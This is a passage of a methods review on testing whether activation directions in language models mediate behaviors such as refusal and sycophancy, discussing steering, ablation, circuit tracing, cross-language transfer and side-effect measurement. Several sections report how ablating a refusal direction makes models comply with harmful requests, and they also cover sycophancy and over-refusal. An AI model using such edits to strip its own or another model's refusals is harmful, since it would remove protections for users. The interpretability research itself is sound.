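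One remedy is to project an edited activation back into the region that natural activations occupy. In the example, this turns the first steered activation into (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Unit 3 becomes inactive and the total returns to zero, so steering no longer appears to work. But the projected point is the average of the two class A activations, and the network doesn't classify it as A. The projection removes the unnatural route, but the result is still not an activation that a class A input produces.

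Another remedy applies when a researcher learns the direction by optimization. Grant and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each edited activation toward the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. On synthetic data, a version of the penalty cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to classes they had not been fitted to. But reducing the divergence doesn't rule out an active hidden route, and they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. The penalty also requires knowing which properties the edited activation should have, which is much easier for a puzzle than for honesty or refusal.

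When testing a fixed steering vector, it helps to report how far steering moves activations from natural ones and to repeat the test in varied contexts.

### Following the push through the model

A researcher can also trace what the added vector does in later layers. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) did this for refusal in *What Drives Representation Steering?* They compared steered and unsteered runs of the same prompts to find which connections between components carried the effect. In three models, about 8% to 11% of the connections after the steering layer recovered 85% of the effect.

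In two of the models, they then compared the difference of means with two vectors found by training. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. Steering with one vector still worked when it could affect only the circuit found for another, whereas random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

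An attention head determines which tokens to read from and what to copy from them. When Cheng and colleagues froze the choice of tokens at its unsteered state, steering lost only 8.8% of its effect on average. When they froze the copied content instead, steering lost 64%. So steering toward or away from refusal mostly changes what the heads copy rather than which tokens they read from.

Cheng and colleagues found the shared circuit by comparing steered runs with unsteered ones, which shows how the added vector takes effect but not how a harmful prompt leads to refusal. The same circuit may also produce ordinary refusals, which would help explain why distinct refusal directions can steer alike. But the circuits might overlap because all the vectors were added at the same layer, and because every circuit probably includes the components that turn an internal signal into the words of a refusal.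 A more direct test would trace the circuit that separates harmful from harmless prompts without steering, then check whether it matches the shared one. The study also covers only one behavior and one steering layer per model.

Gautam and colleagues used a *blocking test* to check whether the effect of an added vector passes through a particular point. They studied consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same way whether or not a prompt contains manipulative framing. In their study, the framing was a user suggesting a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. For each of four training methods, they used the average change that training made to the model's activations on identical prompts as the direction.

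The test has three runs. The first is the untrained model without edits. In the second, they add the direction to the output of an attention or MLP block and record how the residual stream shifts at each later layer. In the third, they add the direction again but subtract the recorded shift at one chosen layer. The outcome is the model's margin in favor of the correct answer over the suggested one. If Δ_add and Δ_block are the average changes in this margin in the second and third runs, then

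mediated fraction = (Δ_add − Δ_block) / Δ_add

For example, if adding the direction raises the margin by 4, but only by 0.2 with blocking, the fraction is (4 − 0.2)/4 = 0.95. Across 32 prompts in Gemma-3-4B, the fraction was close to 1 for all four methods at every intermediate layer Gautam and colleagues blocked. They conclude that the residual stream carries the effect.

That result was nearly guaranteed. Layers communicate only through the residual stream, so subtracting the entire shift at a token restores the stream, and the later layers compute what they would have computed without the shift. The test would give the same result for almost any vector that had an effect. Subtracting only the part of the shift along *r* would be more informative. A fraction near 1 would mean that the effect depends on that coordinate, and a low fraction would mean that it depends mostly on other directions.

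Even this version would only trace an effect that the experimenter had created. Testing whether the direction is the natural cause requires a shift that comes from the prompt. In the sycophancy case, a researcher could run each question with and without the user's wrong suggestion, then, in the run with the suggestion, reset only the coordinate along *r* to its value from the other run. If the model returned to the correct answer, part of the suggestion's ordinary influence would pass through *r*. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not establish a complete causal mechanism.

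## Testing across kinds of prompt

A direction can pass the removal and addition tests on one benchmark and still fail on completeness, because the disposition may have triggers that the benchmark leaves out. For example, a benchmark of harmful requests leaves out other requests that language models refuse, such as transcribing audio they can't hear, saying where they grew up, or summarizing a document that the user forgot to attach.

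### What an average can hide

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, collected 11 kinds of refusal and other non-compliance from four datasets. In one experiment, they ablated a single direction derived from safety prompts and measured how often three models still refused. They used 47 prompts of each kind, all of which the unedited Gemma model had refused.

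| Kind of prompt | Gemma-2 9B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Prompts from an over-refusal test | 4% | 30% | 6% |
| Professional advice | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| General safety | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| Safety, from a non-compliance dataset | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Incomplete requests | 34% | 11% | 15% |
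| Requests that treat the model as human | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Questions with no determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| **Mean** | 19% | 22% | 15% |

In Gemma, 19% of refusals survived on average, but 45% survived in each of the three worst categories. The average was only 5% over the first seven rows, which concern safety or content policy. A researcher who had tested only those categories could reasonably have concluded that the direction accounts for nearly all refusals. A paper should therefore report the result for the worst category as well as the mean.

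The Llama and Qwen columns are harder to interpret because Joad and colleagues chose the prompts by Gemma's behavior alone, so the other two models may never have refused some of them. Llama still refused 43% of one set of safety prompts, so only Gemma shows a clear division between safety prompts and the rest.

The mean also depends on how many prompts of each kind the test contains. When Joad and colleagues ablated another direction in Gemma, they removed 81% of refusals overall, with 97% of the safety and policy refusals removed and 41% of the rest. About 72% of the test prompts concerned safety or policy. Weighting the two groups equally lowers the overall figure to 69%.

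### Choosing the prompts

The reason for the behavior is the most important thing to vary, because different reasons may involve different mechanisms. Topic needs to vary independently of the reason. If every hate-speech prompt were about politics and every incomplete request about computers, a difference between them could reflect the topic instead of the reason for refusing. Joad and colleagues checked for this by sorting their prompts into 18 topics. Each of the 11 kinds of refusal covered many topics, and politics and law appeared in all of them.

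Joad and colleagues also rewrote the prompts used to derive some directions, keeping the topic but changing the reason for refusing, then steered Gemma with the new directions. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites changed the relevant count by at most 7, and two of them moved it slightly the wrong way. They conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but only one of the six rewrites clearly supports this.

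Language, format, system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and conversation length can also change the result. Testing every combination is rarely practical. Eleven reasons, five languages, and three settings each for format, system prompt and length make 1,485 combinations, even without varying the topic. It is easier to start from one plain version of each prompt, vary one feature at a time, and add a random sample of combinations to catch interactions.

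### How many prompts

If a researcher ablates a direction and sees no refusals on 100 prompts from one category, they can rule out only rates of surviving refusals above about 3%, at 95% confidence. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. With *n* prompts the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so Gemma's zeros in the table, each from 47 prompts, are still consistent with a rate of about 6%. Showing that fewer than 1% of refusals survive would take about 300 prompts in every category.

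The worst category needs a second measurement on new prompts, because the highest of several rates, like the best score among many candidate directions, is partly due to luck. If all 11 categories had a true rate of 20% and each were measured on 47 prompts, the highest measured rate would typically be about 29%.

Sampling more answers per prompt is a poor substitute for adding prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger population. Repeating each question does not remove the variation between questions. Suppose that the probability of refusal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the prompts in a category. One answer to each of 100 prompts gives the estimated refusal rate a standard error of 5 percentage points. Twenty answers per prompt reduce it to 3.0, and more answers cannot bring it below 2.9. A researcher who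 treated the 2,000 answers as independent would underestimate the standard error as 1.1 points.

Translations of one prompt aren't independent either. On a math test of 250 questions, each in ten languages, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.9 times the one calculated as if all 2,500 items were independent.

### One refusal mechanism or several

Joad and colleagues also computed a separate direction for each kind of refusal, contrasting 32 prompts of that kind with 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were close, with a cosine of 0.92, while the direction for incomplete requests was almost at right angles to the one from the over-refusal test. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, since directions recomputed from other prompts of the same kind had average cosines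 above 0.95.

Yet adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma had nearly the same effect. The model refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Differences between directions can't be seen when the model refuses almost everything. At 60% of the original strength, refusal of harmless prompts ranged from 47% with the incomplete-request direction to 100% with three of the safety-related ones. The wording of the refusals also varied. When a user asked how to steal money from an old lady, one direction led Gemma to reply that it was an AI and incapable of stealing, and another that it didn't understand.

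Perhaps all these kinds of refusal share one mechanism, with variants. Suppose that each direction is an equal mixture of a shared component *s* and a component *uᵢ* of its own, all at right angles to one another:

*rᵢ* = (*s* + *uᵢ*)/√2

Any two of these directions have a cosine of 0.5. Adding any of them pushes activations along *s*, so they all cause refusal. Ablating one removes only half of the shared component from prompts of another kind, so the model may still refuse some of those prompts. A single shared mechanism could therefore produce all three findings.

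Separate mechanisms could also produce cosines of 0.5, because most of the directions subtract the same harmless average. Suppose the average activations for hate speech, incomplete requests and harmless prompts were (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The two kinds of refusal would have nothing in common, but subtracting the harmless average gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.5.

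A low cosine similarity between two vectors doesn't establish that they act through separate mechanisms either. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed several vectors for the same behavior from the same examples, varying only how they presented the examples to the model. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors steered about equally well.

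A direction built from all kinds of prompt together is a better test. In the shared-component example, ablating the average of the directions removes *s* completely from every kind of prompt. If the 11 directions were unrelated, ablating their average would leave 91% of each intact. Joad and colleagues report that ablating a mixed direction removed 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma, and they take this as evidence of a shared core.

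But their appendix lists the same three figures under other ways of choosing prompts. The Qwen figure is for a direction built from a single dataset, and the other two are for the best of five draws from a filtered set of prompts. Directions built from an even mixture of 33 prompts averaged 35%, 38% and 46% over five draws. Some directions suppress refusal broadly, but mixing the prompts didn't reliably produce one.

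Ablating directions for single kinds of refusal doesn't settle how many mechanisms there are. In Gemma, ablating the hate-speech direction removed less than 1% of all safety and policy refusals. If each kind of refusal had its own mechanism, this should at least have stopped refusals of hate speech. Ablating the safety direction in the table above had removed every hate-speech refusal. The hate-speech direction was therefore probably a poor choice for ablation, and its failure to affect other kinds of refusal is weak evidence either way.

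Joad and colleagues looked for shared structure in another way, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of features of which only a few are active at once. They ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on harmless ones. Any two kinds of refusal had between 73% and 98% of their top 1,000 features in common. This favors a shared core, but lists this long may include many features that hardly differ between refused and harmless prompts, which would inflate the overlap. (The appendix also says that about 88% of the features were common to all 11 lists, which is impossible if some pairs share only 73%.)

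In Gemma, refusals on safety and policy grounds seem to share most of their mechanism, while the other kinds seem to depend partly on something else. To test whether this is a separate mechanism, a researcher would need, for each kind of refusal, a direction shown to stop it, and would then ablate each direction on all the other kinds. If the mechanisms are separate, each direction should stop mainly its own kind. Joad and colleagues didn't have such a set of directions for Gemma, and they say that their interventions aren't meant to establish causal mediation.

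The result also depends partly on what counts as refusal. The classifier scored one answer as a refusal because the model asked what food a friend likes before recommending a restaurant. Human raters disagreed about such cases. If asking for missing information isn't refusing, the safety direction is closer to complete than the table suggests.

### Transfer between languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Ablating the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests across the languages where the models normally refuse. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well, raising compliance to nearly 90% or higher. Adding the English, German or Thai direction reduced compliance to nearly zero in most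 languages.

The exception was Yoruba, in which Gemma-2 9B complied with 57% of harmful requests before any edit. Ablating the English direction raised compliance to 87%, but adding it lowered compliance only to 28%. Wang and colleagues suggest that models comply more outside English because their activations separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yoruba scored higher than German on their measure of separation in Llama-3.1 8B (0.32 against 0.22), yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 4% in German.

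Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The unedited model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. When compliance is already this high, ablation has little room to raise it, so Ivanova divided the change by the room available:

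Δ = (*c*_after − *c*_before) / (1 − *c*_before)

Ablating the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 88% to 98%, an increase of only 10 points but a Δ of 0.81. Ablating the Bashkir direction lowered compliance to 72%, a Δ of −1.30.

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language, but the results are more mixed. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, a Δ of 0.63, and in English from 5% to 33%, a Δ of 0.30. The −1.30 for Bashkir is also a clear effect, though with the opposite sign from the one expected. The choice of layer may be part of the problem. Ivanova compared the directions at layer 30, but the Bashkir direction matched the English one best around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25.

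The English direction transfers better to these languages than their directions do to English. This may be because a researcher has few refusals from which to compute a direction when a model rarely refuses in Bashkir.

Ifebi and colleagues investigated why models fail to refuse harmful requests in some languages. In languages with moderate amounts of training data, such as Turkish and Hindi, probes still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the harmful prompts often had too small a coordinate along the English refusal direction. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes performed close to chance in late layers. Ifebi and colleagues also fitted five refusal directions per model and found that only the first separated harmful from harmless prompts across languages. They didn't ablate any of these directions, so the results are correlational.

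Their account distinguishes a direction's completeness from how often the model refuses. Completeness concerns only the refusals that do occur, so a direction could carry every refusal a model gives in Yoruba even if the model gives very few.

Transfer also occurs in other kinds of language models and for behaviors other than refusal. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal directions transfer between English and Chinese in a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested sentiment directions in 11 languages. In Gemma-3, a direction built from many languages consistently worked better than an English-only one in languages with less training data. So an English direction may not be the best choice for a claim about all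 languages, even when it transfers.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

An average can also hide variation within a single category and language. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two chat models on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about various behaviors. For each prompt, they measured how steering changed the model's preference for the answer that showed the behavior. In several datasets, steering moved the preference in the wrong direction on almost half the prompts.

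Some of this variation came from how the answers were labeled. Some datasets were easier to steer when the target answer was labeled A, and others when it was labeled B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when computing the vectors. An experimenter who always gave the target answer the same letter could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect.

Braun and colleagues later tested 36 such datasets in Llama-2 7B and found that about a third of prompts moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. These counts include tiny changes, and a vector unrelated to the behavior might push about half the prompts each way. A figure of 50% could therefore mean that the vector has no consistent effect, rather than that it reliably reverses the behavior on half the prompts. Tan and colleagues give better evidence of real reversals, because in some datasets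 the prompts formed two separate clusters, one of which moved the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* concludes that a single direction is often too simple to approximate the model's representation of the behavior.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts steering failures into four types. In the most common type, the prompt's activations have a negative coordinate along the steering direction. This type made up 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the family of concepts being steered. The paper attributes these failures to the model not encoding the concept for those prompts. Another 10% to 35% of failures looked like successes on all five measured features, so these features can't predict every failure.

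The results of an addition test should include the share of prompts on which the behavior shifted the wrong way and the size of those shifts. If most of these prompts come from one category, the direction probably doesn't mediate that part of the disposition.

### Instructions and long conversations

Tan and colleagues also added instructions, in the system prompt or the user's message, that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Vectors computed without these instructions still worked fairly well on prompts that included them, but usually less well than on prompts that didn't. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is a problem for addition tests, which aim to produce a behavior in settings where it is normally absent.

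A longer conversation can change which side of a direction an answer falls on, as well as the size of the effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed a conversation about the model's consciousness and tested the direction after each turn. Answers to basic science questions stayed mostly on the correct side. For questions about the topic itself, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, the factual and non-factual answers switched sides.

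The swap occurred even though Lampinen and colleagues had fitted the direction on prompts that included an "opposite day" instruction to give false answers, so that it wouldn't just track the answer the model was about to give. They also found that steering along a direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A science-fiction story presented as a story changed the representations much less than the conversations did, so length alone probably doesn't explain the changes. A researcher can test for such changes by running the same prompts after different numbers of turns, once with a conversation related to the behavior and once with an unrelated conversation of equal length.

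## Measuring damage to other abilities

A model that can no longer write sensible text also no longer refuses, flatters or asks clarifying questions. Any edit that damages the model enough will therefore pass a removal test, so the loss of a behavior is evidence about a direction only if the model keeps its other abilities.

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts, and only 36 after an ablation. That looks like a large effect. But if 60 of the new answers are gibberish, then 36 of the 40 coherent answers are refusals, which is still 90%. The ablation has broken the model without any visible effect on the disposition. If only 4 of the 40 were refusals, it would have affected refusal as well. (The 40 prompts may be unusual, so the fair comparison is with the unedited model's answers to the same 40.)

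Damage can also mislead a researcher who is trying to repair a behavior. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters disabled attention heads until a model's retelling of Cinderella resembled the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Removing a direction associated with the disorder could undo the impairment, but removing random directions undid most of the impairments too, so the repair alone does not show that the impairment acts through that direction. Removing a direction from the intact model also spoiled its answers.

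### What to check

Researchers usually start with general benchmarks such as MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science questions), and GSM8K (math word problems). *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that multiple-choice tests can miss a decline in the quality of the text a model writes.

Loss on ordinary text measures how little probability the model assigns to each actual next token. It is sensitive to small changes, but it may not reveal damage to a specific ability. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares equal-sized disturbances to the direction and the length of activations. Changing the direction raised the loss far more, and judged by loss alone, changing the length would have seemed nearly harmless. Yet changing the length did more damage to grammar, lowering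 accuracy on subject-verb agreement by 20.4%, compared with 1.6% for changing the direction.

People or another model can rate the coherence of the answers themselves. It helps to give raters a separate category for broken output. The aphasia study did this for loops, stray brackets and similar failures, because human experts had judged that the "aphasic" text from earlier methods consisted mostly of such failures.

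For tasks with fixed answers, a simple rule can also detect damage. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) steered a vision-language model along emotion directions. Zhou accepted a steering strength only if the model kept at least 85% of its accuracy at recognizing emotions and answered with the target emotion no more than 80% of the time. Every positive strength for the sadness direction failed because the model labeled nearly every image "sadness". Without the rule, those strengths would have looked the most successful.

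The most informative check is usually to measure a closely related behavior, such as agreement with true statements when the disposition is sycophancy. All these measurements also need a matched random control, because any disturbance to the model would cause some of the damage.

### The capability results for refusal

Arditi and colleagues tested whether removing the refusal direction damaged their 13 models in other ways. They built the ablation into the weights, which is mathematically equivalent to ablating while the model runs. These are the changes, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family:

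| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The changes on the first three tests are small and go in both directions. Some smaller models did worse, such as Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU. TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by as much as 5.9 points in Yi 6B, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

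Arditi and colleagues also measured loss on text that each unedited model had written itself. In Llama-3 8B, ablation raised the loss from 0.195 to 0.213, so the typical probability of the next token fell from about 82% to 81%. Subtracting the refusal vector instead raised the loss to 0.441, a typical probability of about 64%. Subtraction pushes activations on harmless prompts well outside their normal range, while ablation leaves them closer to it, so side effects depend on the edit as well as the direction.

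The selection procedure had already rejected candidate directions that disturbed the model on harmless prompts, so the low damage after ablation isn't typical of difference-of-means directions.

The fall on TruthfulQA could be damage or part of the disposition. Arditi and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because the test includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unedited Llama-3 8B rejected the premise. The edited model answered that there was no definitive proof, but offered reasons why a government might hide the truth. Rejecting a loaded question is a lot like refusing a request, and one mechanism could plausibly do both.

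This can't easily explain the whole fall, though. The optimized directions of Wollschläger and colleagues also controlled refusal, but they reduced TruthfulQA accuracy less than the difference of means did, so some of the fall seems to come from the choice of direction rather than from the loss of refusal. A researcher could sort the questions by whether the unedited model rejects their premise. If accuracy falls mostly on questions whose premise the model rejects, the fall is probably part of a broader disposition. A fall on plain factual questions would look more like damage.

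### Closely related behaviors

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested whether a direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Llama-3 8B also reduced justified agreement. In separate conversations, the user took opposite sides of the same question, such as whether cats are better than dogs. A model that agrees with both sides is probably deferring to the user, but one that agrees with only one side may just have an opinion. For example, Llama-3 seemed to favor books over movies.

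Adding the direction cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, and by 14% on true statements, such as that the Earth is round. Agreement had been above 90% in both groups, so the gap wasn't due to different starting points. The direction is therefore not specific to sycophancy, but it doesn't reduce all agreement equally. The answers were still mostly valid at this dose but broke down at twice the dose, where any further fall in agreement would have been hard to interpret.

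An uneven effect like this doesn't establish that two behaviors have different mechanisms. One of them may simply be more fragile, so that any moderate disturbance affects it first. Neuropsychologists deal with the same problem by looking for a *double dissociation*, in which one injury impairs the first ability and spares the second, while another injury does the reverse. Here is an invented example with two directions and two behaviors:

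| | Refusal | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 90% | 80% |
| Refusal direction ablated | 20% | 78% |
| Tool-use direction ablated | 88% | 25% |

In the table's last row, refusal survives an edit that nearly eliminates tool use, which rules out the explanation that refusal is just the more fragile behavior. The first two rows alone would leave that explanation open. The two behaviors may still share some of their mechanism, but each depends on something that the other largely doesn't.

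A double dissociation can also depend on the size of the disturbance. In the comparison of direction and length, changing the length damaged grammar about 13 times as much as changing the direction at one size of disturbance, but less than three times as much when the disturbance was twice as large.

The rate of each behavior must also have room to rise or fall. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed separate directions for agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. In their main experiment, adding the false-agreement direction increased false agreement and barely changed true agreement, while subtracting the true-agreement direction reduced true agreement and barely changed false agreement.

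A single direction for agreement in general could produce this apparent double dissociation between agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones. The unedited model almost never agreed with false claims and always agreed with true ones, so adding such a direction could raise only false agreement, and subtracting it could lower only true agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues have other evidence for the distinction, including that each direction still works after they remove its overlap with the others. The result for praise is clearer because praise and false agreement could both rise, and adding the direction for either one raised that behavior with little effect on the other.

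The two studies' findings on agreement probably differ because they used different contrasts. Buchan subtracted the average activation for all agreement from that for all disagreement, which gives a direction for agreement in general. Vennemeyer and colleagues separated true agreement from false. The choice of layer may also have contributed, since Buchan steered at layer 8 of 32, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical in early layers and diverged only later.

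### How far side effects spread

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects more broadly, with five steering methods and 18 datasets. They call unintended changes *entanglement* and summarize them as

entanglement = √(average squared change on the other tests)

For example, if three tests don't change and a fourth changes by 20 points, the entanglement is √(400/4) = 10 points. Squaring gives large changes extra weight and treats improvements the same as losses.

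Entanglement was below 2% for reasoning tests in every case. It was highest for social behaviors, such as sycophancy, and for moral and political judgments, where it exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1 8B and was about 5% in the other two main models. General benchmarks therefore tend to measure the abilities that are damaged least. Ablating the refusal direction affected nearly everything except one test of expert-level reasoning. The effect on moral judgment was severe in Llama-3.1 8B but negligible in Qwen2.5 7B. Siu and colleagues used the same kind of filter as Arditi and colleagues to reject disruptive directions, and entanglement often more than doubled without it.

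A long list of side effects may have only a few causes. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward about 50 behaviors each and scored the answers for 67 behaviors. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points. A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation. A direction that appears to affect twenty behaviors may therefore mostly be making answers longer and more detailed. Controlling for word count wouldn't be enough, because length alone explained at most 19% of the measured effects.

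Side effects between two behaviors can also be asymmetric. In one model, steering toward thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty reduced thoroughness. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict this difference. In Ong and colleagues' data, similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and similarity to the refusal direction was not positively correlated with the effect on refusal.

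Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about refusal in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered models with vectors for other traits, and in five of six models a vector's overlap with the refusal direction closely tracked the change in the model's refusals. Steering also changed how often models refused harmless requests. The results may differ because Li and colleagues tested prompts designed to put pressure on refusal, whereas Ong and colleagues averaged over six sets of prompts, only one of which was borderline harmful.

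When Li and colleagues removed the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction, the effect on refusal usually shrank by only 15% to 25%, so the overlap wasn't the main cause. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the part they removed. Either way, a low cosine with the refusal direction doesn't show that a vector leaves refusal unchanged, so refusal still has to be measured.

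### An index of specificity

Zhou's study of emotions includes a number for specificity. Zhou switched off a set of neurons selected for one emotion and measured recall, the share of images of each emotion that the model labeled correctly:

specificity index = |change in recall for the target emotion| / average |change in recall for the other classes|

The index was 27.0 for fear, 18.0 for happiness and 3.0 for sadness. These figures depend on changes in very few images. The test had 70 images per class, and recall for fear fell by 0.129, or nine images. The other three classes had a net change of one image, an average of one third each, and 9 ÷ ⅓ = 27. If the net change had been two images, the index would have been 13.5, and if it had been zero, the index would have been infinite. It is therefore better to report the changes themselves, with confidence intervals, alongside any ratio.

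The index also doesn't measure the specificity of the fear direction, because Zhou computed it for neurons. Zhou tested the direction on a different task, judging from photographs whether buildings were unsafe after an earthquake. Adding the direction raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged from 27% to 76%. A happiness direction and a random direction of matched length had little effect. Unlike the fear direction, the very specific fear neurons also had little effect when switched off or amplified.

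Zhou then separately measured the model's ability to tell unsafe buildings from others (*d′*) and how much evidence it requires before calling a building unsafe (the criterion). Steering along the fear direction lowered *d′* by 0.49, but steering along the random direction lowered it by 0.60, so that loss looks like general damage. The criterion fell by 1.52 with the fear direction and by only 0.45 with the random one, so most of that shift was specific to the fear direction. The comparison used only 65 buildings and one random direction at this dose, but it shows how a random control can separate a direction's specific effect from general damage.

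### When damage counts against a mediation claim

If matched random edits damage the model and remove the disposition as much as removing the tested direction does, the removal test doesn't support the claim that the direction mediates the disposition. If the output becomes incoherent only when the tested direction is removed, the direction matters for something, but the researcher can't tell whether the disposition depends on it. The claim may still be true, but this result doesn't support it.

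A gentler edit can resolve this question. In the RWKV model, for instance, setting the coordinate to its average on harmless prompts kept the text fluent, while setting it to zero did not. If the disposition returned in full along with fluency, that would refute the claim that it depends on the part of the coordinate that varies with the prompt.

If the model remains coherent, side effects alone don't refute a claim of mediation, because a mediator can have more than one effect. Aspirin can mediate part of a drug's effect on a disease and also cause bleeding. Similarly, a direction for agreement in general may mediate sycophantic agreement. Buchan's result rules out the claim that this direction is specific to sycophancy, but not the claim that it mediates sycophancy. But if a claim includes a limit on side effects, such as less than a 5-point fall in agreement with true statements, exceeding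 that limit refutes the claim as written.

The hardest case is a direction that carries something the disposition depends on, such as the model's understanding of what a user is asking. Ablating it could stop refusals because the model no longer recognizes harmful requests. The direction would still be a mediator, but calling it a refusal mechanism would be misleading. Llama-3.1 8B may partly fit this case, since ablating its refusal direction damaged moral judgment in tests by Siu and colleagues and by Reblitz-Richardson. There is better evidence that the direction is specific to refusal in OLMo-3 7B, where ablation hardly changed moral judgment.

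## Explaining the behavior that survives removal

Removing a direction usually weakens a disposition without eliminating it. For example, when Jalal-Kamali ablated a direction at all 80 layers of a Llama model, the model still asked clarifying questions on 14 of 100 prompts, down from 44. The residual behavior may come from a separate mechanism, but it may also have more mundane explanations, and each needs a different test.

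| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly estimated direction | Recompute the direction from many more prompts | Less of the behavior survives |
| Parallel route | Ablate a second direction, alone and together with the first | The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects |
| Self-repair | Ablate the direction while holding suspected backups at their unedited values | The behavior falls further |
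| Text already written | Keep the edit the same and change the text | The behavior changes with the text |
| Nonlinear encoding | Remove everything a linear probe can find, then swap the rest of the activation | The swap still changes the behavior |

### A badly estimated direction

A direction computed from a limited number of prompts is noisy, so ablating it misses part of the signal. Researchers can estimate how much by computing the direction twice, from separate halves of the prompts. In Jalal-Kamali's study, the two halves gave directions with a cosine of 0.82. If their errors were independent and about equally large, each had a cosine of about √0.82 = 0.91 with the direction that unlimited prompts would give. Ablating either one would then leave 1 − 0.82 = 18% of the signal along that direction, which might be enough to trigger a clarifying question on the most ambiguous prompts.

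With more prompts, the cosine between the halves should rise and the residual behavior should shrink. If the cosine reaches 0.98 but a quarter of the behavior still survives, noise is probably not the reason. But more prompts of the same kind won't fix a confounded direction.

### Parallel routes

Suppose that the direction is accurate but the model has two routes to the behavior, A and B. The unedited model always shows the behavior, and it never does without both routes. The effect of removing one depends on how they combine:

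| How the routes combine | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Both are necessary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Each contributes half | 50% | 50% | 0% |

If either route is enough, each single ablation makes its route look irrelevant. If both are necessary, each route seems to account for all of the behavior, and the two effects add up to 200%. Joint ablation reveals the interaction:

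interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

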